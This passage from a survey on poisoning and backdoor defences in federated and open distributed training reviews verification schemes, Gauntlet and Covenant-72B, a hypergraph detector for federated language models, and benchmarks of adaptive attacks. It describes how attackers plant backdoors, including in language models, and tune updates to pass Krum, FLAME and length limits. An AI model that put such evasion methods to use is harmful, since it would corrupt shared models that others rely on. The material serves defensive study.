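Nodes can check the aggregation because, when centred clipping is repeated until the result *x* stops changing, the clipped differences between the pieces and *x* add up to zero. With the example values 1.0, 1.1, 0.9, 1.0 and −10 and a clipping radius of 0.5, *x* is 0.875. The honest nodes' clipped differences add up to 0.5, and the attacker's is −0.5. If the node responsible for this piece reports 0.5 instead, the sum is 1.4. For longer pieces, the nodes use a random vector, as in EIFL. Once the aggregating node has committed to its result, each node takes the dot product of its clipped difference and the vector and broadcasts the resulting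 number, and these numbers must add up to zero.

An accomplice could report a false number to make the sum come out right, but random recomputation can expose this too. Suppose seven of 16 nodes are malicious and there is one validator per step. If the nodes draw the validator and its target uniformly at random, an honest validator checks a given attacker in 3.75% of steps. An attacker who cheats once will probably escape detection, but the chance of escaping after cheating in 100 steps is about 2%.

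Some misconduct, such as refusing to send data, leaves no proof. In such cases, a node may remove another from training only if it leaves too. If one of the seven attackers uses this rule to remove one of the nine honest nodes, six attackers remain among 14 nodes, and the attackers' share falls from 43.8% to 42.9%.

Gorbunov and colleagues tested the method with this mix of 16 nodes, seven of them malicious, on CIFAR-10. The attackers behaved honestly for 1,000 steps and then attacked in every step. The honest nodes usually banned all seven within 150 steps. With strong clipping, one validator was enough for the model to recover from every attack except "A Little Is Enough", which required two validators, an eighth of the nodes' computing power. Without attackers, the method was 0.6 percentage points less accurate with strong clipping than plain averaging, and 0.1 points more accurate with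 weak clipping.

They also trained ALBERT-large, a language model, on 16 machines with seven attackers and one validator. Some attacks made the model much worse for a time, but it recovered in far less time than restarting training would have taken. They left out "A Little Is Enough", the hardest attack in the image test, because the attackers would have needed an extra exchange of data in every step.

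A new node has to compute correct gradients for many steps before its work counts, so an attacker with many identities needs enough computing power to do this for each one. Mixed hardware may be a practical problem because different graphics chips can round the same calculation differently, which would make an honest node's gradient fail the hash comparison.

### Gauntlet: scoring strangers' contributions

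Recomputation also penalises a node that departs from the prescribed calculation in a useful way, for example by training on more data. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs*, wanted to encourage such improvements. Their system, Gauntlet, pays participants for updates that make the model better. It runs on Bittensor, a blockchain on which anyone can register a node. A special node called a validator scores the others, mainly by how much an update Δ lowers the loss of the current model θ on data *D*:

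score = *L*(θ, *D*) − *L*(θ − βΔ, *D*)

The small factor β limits the test step because single updates are noisier than the aggregate. Testing is slow, so the validator scored only five nodes per round in the first run. It ranked them against each other and used the results to adjust their long-term ratings, much like chess ratings.

A node could earn a good score by copying another node's update. Gauntlet therefore assigns each node its own portion of the training data in every round. The validator measures how much the node's update lowers the loss on this portion and on random data. If the loss falls by 0.008 on the assigned data and 0.005 on random data, the node has probably trained on its assignment. A copied update should show no consistent advantage on the assigned data. The validator multiplies the node's long-term rating by a running record of these comparisons.

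The validator also runs checks that need less computation, which lets it cover more nodes. Each node must submit its update on time and in the right format, along with two parameters from each part of its model. If these parameters are more than about three training steps away from the validator's, the node fails the check. Each failure cuts the node's record by a quarter, so five in a row cut it by 76%. The 15 highest-scoring nodes then contribute equally to the aggregate.

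A node's payment grows with the square of the difference between its score and the lowest score, to discourage participants from splitting their hardware between many identities (Sybil nodes). If this difference were proportional to computing power, one node with ten chips would earn 100 units, while ten nodes with one chip each would earn 10 in total. This makes Sybil nodes less profitable, but does not deter an attacker who cares more about damaging the model than earning money.

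Lidin and colleagues trained a model with 1.2 billion parameters this way for 20,000 rounds. It matched a conventionally trained model on one of three standard tests and came within half a percentage point on the other two. They acknowledge that Gauntlet may miss some malicious behaviour and that a node can send one very harmful update before its score falls. To limit the damage, nodes rescale all updates to the same length before combining them, but a backdoor triggered by a rare phrase could still pass.

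Gauntlet also keeps some of the central control that gossip training avoids. Several validators can set the payments together, but in this run the one with the most money at stake chose the 15 contributors and gave newcomers the saved models. All updates passed through commercial cloud storage. An earlier version let the nodes' models drift apart, as in gossip training, but the validator then had trouble telling whether a poor score came from a bad update or from a difference between its own model and the node's.

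### Larger open training runs in 2026

*Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, March 2026) describes a later, much larger training run that used Gauntlet. The run produced a model with 72 billion parameters, trained on about 1.1 trillion tokens, or pieces of text. At least 70 different nodes contributed, each expected to have at least eight high-end graphics chips. The model answered 67.1% of questions correctly on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, compared with 65.6% for Meta's older Llama 2 model of similar size. Only approved participants could help train two earlier models built over the internet, INTELLECT-1 and Psyche Consilience.

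The run kept Gauntlet's loss scores and added a negative score for nodes whose updates improved the model more on random data than on the data assigned to them. It also scaled updates relative to their median length. On average, 24.4 nodes submitted updates in each round and 16.9 contributed to the model. Some updates failed the checks or were of low quality, but the organisers also capped contributors at 20 and kept spare nodes ready to replace any that left, so the gap does not show how many nodes were attackers. The published benchmarks do not test for backdoors.

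BlockEden.xyz's *Bittensor's SN3 Bets the Network on a Trillion-Parameter Training Run* (2026) describes plans for an even larger run, an attempt to train a trillion-parameter model on the same part of Bittensor after a governance crisis. The company Pluralis trained a 7.5-billion-parameter model on more than 1,700 consumer-grade graphics chips in June, according to Fair Observer's *You Don't Need Data Centers to Win the AI Race* (2026). Checking each participant gets harder as the number of participants grows. If each of 1,700 chips were a separate node, a validator that scored five per round would need 340 rounds to score them all once.

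Another recent defence looks at relationships within groups of updates, though it works only with a central server. Li, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Byzantine-Resilient Federated Large Language Model via Hypergraph Message Passing*, designed it for nodes that adapt an existing language model. The "messages" in the title are numbers that pass between parts of the detector, not between the nodes. In each round, the server does the following:

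1. It forms a group around every update, made up of that update and the ones most similar to it. An update can belong to several groups. This structure is a hypergraph, in which one connection can join more than two items.
2. A small neural network summarises the members of each group and passes the summary back to them. After several repetitions, each update's description reflects the groups it belongs to.
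3. The network tries to reconstruct the groups from these descriptions. It also compares each node's description with the one from the previous round.
4. The server computes a suspicion score ζ from the reconstruction errors and the change since the last round. It multiplies the node's usual weight by *e*^(−ζ/τ), where τ is a setting, and rescales all the weights to add up to 1.

If τ is 1, a score of 1 multiplies the weight by 0.37 and a score of 3 multiplies it by 0.05. Li and colleagues tested the method on two small language models that sorted news stories and questions by topic. With it, accuracy was 0.7 to 1.2 percentage points higher than with the best of three other defences, Multi-Krum, FoolsGold and FLTrust. Li and colleagues define the attacker's goal as a high attack success rate, but they measured only accuracy, the model's uncertainty and how well it predicts text, none of which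 directly shows whether an attack succeeded.

In gossip training, a node could run this detector only on the models its neighbours send. With two neighbours, as in the ring, the node would have almost no groups to compare. An open run like Covenant-72B would suit the detector better, because the validator can read every node's update.

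## What comparative tests and deployed systems show

Most results so far are hard to compare because they come from papers that introduced a defence and also chose the attacks, data and settings for testing it. *BackFed* (Dao, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for backdoors, attributes this to differing settings, programming errors and unrealistic assumptions. It also reports that known defences fail in new ways under practical conditions. Other recent studies also test many attacks or defences under shared conditions, but they differ on how strong an attacker to assume.

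### Seventeen defences under the same attacks

FLPoison, the benchmark that Zhang and colleagues published with their survey *SoK*, tests 17 defences against 15 attacks. It runs each pairing on MNIST digits and on CIFAR-10, with similar and with different data across the nodes, and with two training methods. Depending on the method, nodes either send one gradient per round or make several passes over their data before sending an update. This gives 2,040 combinations.

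Eight of the attacks manipulate updates to lower accuracy. Averaged over these attacks and all settings, accuracy on digits was 92.0% with FLTrust, which compares updates with the server's own, and 62.4% with plain averaging. On CIFAR-10, it was 72.0% with FLTrust and 57.2% with plain averaging. FLTrust's accuracy was lower on CIFAR-10 mostly because the task is harder. Without an attack, average accuracy over all the defences was 95.1% on digits and 71.2% on CIFAR-10.

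The table shows accuracy under the same eight attacks, averaged over the two training methods. DnC is a filter that finds the direction in which updates vary most and removes the updates furthest along it.

| | Digits, similar data | Digits, different data | CIFAR-10, similar data | CIFAR-10, different data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 73% | 52% | 60% | 54% |
| FLTrust | 94% | 90% | 74% | 70% |
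| DnC | 96% | 70% | 76% | 64% |
| FLAME | 90% | 63% | 75% | 60% |
| Coordinate-wise median | 89% | 56% | 72% | 66% |
| Krum | 71% | 46% | 70% | 51% |
| Bucketing with Krum | 49% | 28% | 48% | 34% |

When the nodes had similar data, several defences kept accuracy on digits close to normal. Only FLTrust did so when the nodes' data differed, but it had an advantage over the others because the server's clean examples came from the same distribution as the nodes' data.

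One of the attacks, MinMax, does more damage when nodes hold different data, because honest updates then vary more and leave the attacker more room. Each malicious node moves its update as far as it can in a harmful direction while staying no farther from any honest update than the two most distant honest updates are from each other. For a single parameter, the attacker can go no lower than 0.9 if the honest values range from 0.9 to 1.1, but it can send −2 if they range from −2 to 4. In the tests on digits where nodes sent one gradient per round, accuracy under this attack, averaged over all defences, was 87.2% with similar data and 27.6% with different data.

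### Why some defences did worse than none

On digits, six defences scored below plain averaging: Krum, Multi-Krum (which averages several selected updates), Bulyan, the trimmed mean, the geometric median and bucketing. One reason is that a rule can lose useful updates even without an attack. Shejwalkar and colleagues compared rules on CIFAR-10 with 1,000 nodes that held different data. Accuracy was 86.6% with plain averaging, 84.2% with the coordinate-wise median, 81.1% with Bulyan and 46.9% with Krum. The trimmed mean and a limit on the length of updates matched plain averaging, so the drop in accuracy depends heavily on the rule.

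Settings that suit one dataset may fail on another. FoolsGold, which treats nodes with similar updates as suspicious, could not complete any of the CIFAR-10 tests because of its settings. DeepSight completed some of them but scored below plain averaging.

Bucketing's low scores are harder to explain, since it had helped Krum in its designers' own tests. Attackers may have corrupted more of the group averages than Krum can tolerate. But bucketing also scored 48% accuracy on digits under FLPoison's other seven attacks, while plain averaging scored 90%. The problem may therefore lie in how the benchmark set up bucketing, so these scores are weak evidence against the method.

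The models were also small, and every node, including the attackers, took part in every round. Nguyen, Bettinelli and colleagues (2026) warn in *From Data Heterogeneity to Convergence* that results on MNIST can look more general than they are, because its classes are balanced and easy to tell apart.

### A different ranking for backdoors

The other seven attacks involve false training data, and most of them plant backdoors. This table gives their average success rates:

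| | Digits | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 76.7% | 57.9% |
| FLTrust | 18.8% | 46.3% |
| FLAME | 22.2% | 17.9% |
| DnC | 53.2% | 17.6% |
| Bulyan | 27.8% | 11.3% |
| Krum | 29.1% | 9.0% |
| Multi-Krum | 32.5% | 8.6% |
| Norm clipping | 75.6% | 54.5% |

FLTrust was the best defence against attacks on accuracy, but it let many backdoors through on CIFAR-10. Multi-Krum was the best defence against backdoors on CIFAR-10, but it scored below plain averaging when attackers tried to lower accuracy on digits. An operator who chose a defence using only one of these tests could easily pick the wrong one for the other kind of attack.

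Norm clipping hardly reduced the attack's success rate. A cryptographic proof that each update was within the limit would not have helped. A tighter limit might have worked better, but it would also have clipped more updates from honest participants.

In a separate test on digits, Zhang and colleagues raised the number of attackers from 5 to 24 among 50 nodes. Under attacks meant to lower accuracy, FLTrust and DnC lost about 1% of accuracy, while FLAME lost about 20% and Krum about 35%. Krum's guarantee no longer applies with 24 attackers, so its failure there is unsurprising.

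### Attackers who know the defence

A benchmark can also make a defence look strong because nobody tuned the attack to the dataset. In FLPoison, the "A Little Is Enough" attack reduced average accuracy on digits from 95.1% to 57.6%, but on CIFAR-10 only from 71.2% to 70.1%. Zhang and colleagues explain that the attack's standard formula made its changes too small for CIFAR-10, and that an attacker would have to tune it by hand.

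*Hammer and Anvil* (Fenaux, Wang and colleagues, 2025) designs a separate attack for each defence instead. The attacker knows the defence's rule and settings, and sees all the honest updates before sending its own. The main tests used CIFAR-10 and 20 nodes. The table shows how few malicious nodes it took to break each defence. The paper appears to count a defence as broken once the backdoor works more than half the time.

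| Defence | Malicious nodes needed | Attack success with that number | Attack success with 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 99.6% | 100% |
| Krum | 1 | 97.3% | 100% |
| Limit on length | 1 | 90.5% | 100% |
| Fine-tuning on clean data | 1 | 87.5% | 98.7% |
| Median of group averages | 2 | 99.8% | 100% |
| FLAME | 2 | 55.6% | 98.3% |
| Multi-Metrics | 4 | 98.9% | 99.3% |

Multi-Metrics compares updates by two kinds of distance and by direction, then keeps the 30% that look most typical. It also weights nodes by the number of training examples they report, so a malicious node that gets through the filter can claim a huge dataset and dominate the average.

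To attack Krum, the attacker first simulates it to see whether the server would select the attacker's preferred update. If not, the attacker searches along the line between that update and the honest mean for the most harmful point that Krum would still select. Each step halves the range, so ten steps narrow it to about a thousandth of its original length. The attack can succeed because honest updates scatter around their mean, so a point near the mean can be closer to most of them than they are to each other. Krum uses only one update, so if it selects the attacker's, that update becomes the entire aggregate.

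If the defense limits the length of updates, the attacker makes its update exactly as long as allowed. To get past FLAME, it trains its update to point in nearly the same direction as the accepted updates and makes it long enough to still have an effect after clipping and noise.

Fenaux and colleagues designed attacks on 13 defences but tested them on only seven, including two versions of the group-average median. They expect the other attacks to work because the defences use similar ideas, which is plausible but untested in their experiments.

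### Combining a filter with clean-up

Fenaux and colleagues explain these failures by the distance between malicious and honest updates. Filters and robust rules stop updates that are far from the honest ones but let nearby ones through. Fine-tuning the model on clean data can erase a weak backdoor, but erasing a strong one would also damage the model's ordinary abilities. A filter should therefore force the attacker to stay close enough to the honest updates that fine-tuning can remove the backdoor.

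Their clean-up method, clipped super-fine-tuning, trains the global model on 2,000 clean images. It uses a changing learning rate that is high at first, and it limits the size of gradients so that the high rate does not destroy the model. They combined it with each of the other defences:

| Defence combined with fine-tuning | Malicious nodes needed | Attack success | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLAME | Not broken with 8 | 13.7% | 74.9% |
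| Krum | Not broken with 8 | 26.9% | 76.0% |
| Multi-Metrics | Not broken with 8 | 35.5% | 79.6% |
| Limit on length | 4 | 67.9% | 83.5% |
| Median of group averages | 2 | 84.7% | 79.1% |

The first three combinations are much better than either part alone, and they also held up when nodes had different data and when the task was to recognise digits. But the combination with Multi-Metrics, though classed as "not broken", still let the backdoor work on more than a third of the chosen inputs. Standard attacks that ignored the defence succeeded only 3% to 4% of the time against this combination, so an operator who tested it only with those attacks would greatly underestimate the risk.

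The combinations also reduced accuracy. With eight attackers, an undefended model had 84.6% accuracy, 5 to 10 points more than the combinations that withstood the attacks. The combinations also need clean data, though less than a single node typically holds. If the clean data contain no examples of a rare disease, for instance, fine-tuning might weaken the model's ability to recognise it.

The combinations also may not have faced their strongest attacker. Fenaux and colleagues reused the attacks designed for the filters, arguing that the best attack on a filter is also the best one on the combination. They characterize each update only by its distance from the honest mean, but two updates at the same distance may differ in how well they survive fine-tuning. An attacker with some clean data could simulate the fine-tuning and pick the update that survives it better.

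### Few attackers and irregular participation

Chen and colleagues assume the opposite, that an attacker has limited access and cannot count on taking part. Their test system, TFLlib, has 100 nodes, and the server picks ten at random each round. Between 1% and 10% of the nodes are malicious, and these can see one another's updates but not the honest nodes' updates. Chen and colleagues argue that a malicious node that waited for the slowest honest node would risk missing the deadline for sending its own update.

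The simulation also varies the nodes' data, devices and connections. Slower devices do less training, and nodes with poor connections may fail to deliver their updates. The server uses federated averaging. The six datasets cover images, news stories, film reviews, purchases and hospital records.

Many backdoors worked almost every time under idealised conditions. Under practical conditions, several still worked on images and text, but results on tabular data varied widely. On hospital records, for example, a backdoor based on rare inputs remained effective, while three other attacks had much lower success rates. Adding malicious nodes did not always make an attack stronger, and some attacks succeeded in one round but not in the next.

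Chen and colleagues tested no defences, so these results do not show that defences are unnecessary or that they work. They published results only for backdoors, although TFLlib also includes nine attacks on general performance. They also ruled out enlarging updates because this visibly harms accuracy. Model replacement, one of the weaker attacks, normally depends on enlargement, so this rule may partly explain its poor results.

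### What random selection prevents

Chen and colleagues support their case with the one in 100,000 chance that a given node is selected in five consecutive rounds. But an attacker with several nodes doesn't need the same one to be selected every time. If ten of the 100 nodes are malicious, about 67% of rounds include at least one of them. The chance of this happening in five consecutive rounds is about 13%.

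The attacker also does not need consecutive rounds. Over the 2,000 rounds of the CIFAR-10 test, a single malicious node would take part about 200 times. Random selection makes it hard to dominate any one round, but it leaves many opportunities for a slow attack.

Sampling nodes each round can also expose a robust rule to more attackers than it tolerates. Suppose 20 of 100 nodes are malicious and the server picks ten at random per round. The average round includes two attackers, and Krum can tolerate three among ten nodes. But about 11% of rounds, or roughly 55 out of 500, will include four or more. If an operator sets a rule's tolerance from the average share of attackers, the number of attackers will therefore regularly exceed it. Sampling more nodes per round makes the share of attackers vary less.

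### The dispute over realistic attackers

The three studies make very different assumptions:

| | FLPoison | Hammer and Anvil | TFLlib |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest share of malicious nodes | 48% | 40% | 10% |
| What attackers see | Depends on the attack; some see honest updates | Every honest update and the defence's settings | Only malicious nodes' own updates |
| Defences tested | 17 | 7, alone or combined | None |
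| Main result | Defences weaken when data differ | Single defences fail; some combinations hold | Several backdoors weaken or become unstable |

The view that realistic attacks are weak goes back to a 2021 paper by Shejwalkar and colleagues. In their tests, when 1% of devices were compromised and the server used a robust aggregation rule, attacks lowered accuracy by less than 1% in most settings. Limiting the length of updates protected about as well as more complicated methods. Capping how much data each node contributes was also effective against false data, because more false data produces longer and more harmful updates.

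This is a good argument for trying simple defences first, but it does not cover backdoors, some of which still work when the length of updates is limited. Attacks meant to cause general damage also sometimes succeed against plain averaging. On a dataset of purchases, manipulated updates from one device in 10,000 lowered accuracy from 85.4% to 76.4%.

How hard it is to control enough devices also depends on how many the attacker needs. Almost no attacker could control the quarter of a billion phones in the earlier Gboard example, but controlling one in 10,000 would take 100,000 phones. If 1,000 phones take part in each round, about one round in ten would then include a compromised one. An attacker who can register fake devices doesn't need to compromise any phones.

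The assumptions in *Hammer and Anvil* are less extreme for a network of 20 hospitals, where one compromised hospital makes up 5% of the network and can take part in every round. Shejwalkar and colleagues' point about contracts and professional maintenance still applies, but contracts do not stop an intruder who has taken over a hospital's systems.

The assumption that the attacker has complete knowledge is harder to justify, because encrypted connections and secure aggregation normally keep one node from reading another's update. Fenaux and colleagues defend it by comparison with cryptography, where designers prefer systems that hold even against an attacker with unrealistic advantages. Surviving such a test is therefore strong evidence for a defence, but failing it is less informative, because the defence may still stop an attacker who has to guess the honest updates.

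These tests therefore suit different decisions. Someone choosing a defence for an important medical model should know the worst case. Someone deciding whether a phone keyboard needs a resource-intensive defence also needs an estimate of how well attacks work under ordinary conditions.

### What software platforms offer

Deployed systems have used much simpler protection than the research literature proposes. Shejwalkar and colleagues wrote that plain averaging was the only method used to combine model updates in the applications they knew of, including Gboard, Apple's Siri and credit scoring at the Chinese bank WeBank.

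Chen and colleagues' survey of 14 software platforms found that 11 listed no defence against manipulated updates. Of the other three, IBM's platform offered Krum, while Flower and Alibaba's FederatedScope offered both Krum and Bulyan. More than half of the industry platforms lacked secure aggregation. Some of these use other encryption, but where the server can read individual updates, it could screen them directly.

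Flower now offers more than the survey lists. Its strategy documentation includes Krum, Multi-Krum, Bulyan, a median and a trimmed mean alongside plain averaging. It also includes four methods that clip updates and add noise for privacy. The operator has to choose one of these rules and set its tolerance. The documentation does not include FLTrust or FLAME, which did well in FLPoison.

The survey did not cover NVIDIA FLARE. NVIDIA's security overview lists manipulated updates and backdoors as concerns and calls for detecting malicious or faulty updates. But the protections it lists are identity checks, encrypted connections, privacy filters, audit logs, checks for unsafe program components and protected hardware. None of these is a robust aggregation rule or a test for harmful updates. FLARE uses mutual TLS connections by default, so it protects better against outsiders than against a legitimate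 participant who sends a harmful update.

Some commercial software includes such defences. OctaiPipe's *Adversarial Fortification* describes alerts that identify which devices failed a security check and which checks they failed. OctaiPipe can also combine model updates using a median, but plain averaging is the default. Operators who want to run their own tests can use ByzFL, a research library from the Swiss university EPFL and the French institute INRIA that provides robust aggregation rules and simulated attacks.

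The comparative studies described here all simulated their attacks, so they don't show how often anyone attacks deployed federated systems. None of them reports a real attack on such a system, but that is weak evidence of safety, because a server that averages updates without examining them is unlikely to notice a backdoor, especially if accuracy stays normal.

### What a sound test has to measure

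A test should first measure accuracy without an attack, both with and without the defence. Otherwise, readers cannot tell how much accuracy was lost to the attack and how much was lost because the defence rejected useful updates. The test should also report accuracy for each class and each group of nodes.

Attack success should be measured over several rounds. Chen and colleagues average it over the last 10% of rounds and calculate how much it varies. Suppose a backdoor works 90% of the time in half of those rounds and 10% in the others. The average is 50% and the standard deviation is 40 points, whereas a test of the final round alone would give either 90% or 10%. This instability gives users only limited protection, because the operator might release a model from a round in which the backdoor works 90% of the time.

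Combining the measurements into one score can hide important differences. Zhang and colleagues divide accuracy under attack by normal accuracy, then add 1 minus the attack success rate, so a perfect score is 2. A defence scores 1.75 if it keeps all the accuracy but lets the backdoor work 25% of the time, or if it stops the backdoor completely but loses a quarter of the accuracy. Operators would usually treat these as different problems.

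Tests should also count the honest nodes that a defence excludes. Neither FLPoison nor *Hammer and Anvil* reports this number. If ten of 100 nodes are malicious, a filter that excludes all ten and 30 of the 90 honest nodes still has a detection rate of 100%.

Finally, a test should measure running time. In FLPoison's timing test, robust rules such as Krum and the median took 15 to 53 times as long as plain averaging. DnC took 735 times as long and DeepSight 1.71 million times, partly because DeepSight runs every model on up to 20,000 random inputs. For most rules the added time is still short, because averaging updates for a small network is almost instant. If averaging took a tenth of a millisecond, DnC would take a negligible 0.07 seconds per round, but DeepSight would take nearly three minutes.

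One of the strongest attacks in FLPoison repeatedly simulates Krum to find an update that the server will accept, and it took 97 times as long as normal training. A hospital server might have time to run it, but a phone would probably miss the deadline for the training round.
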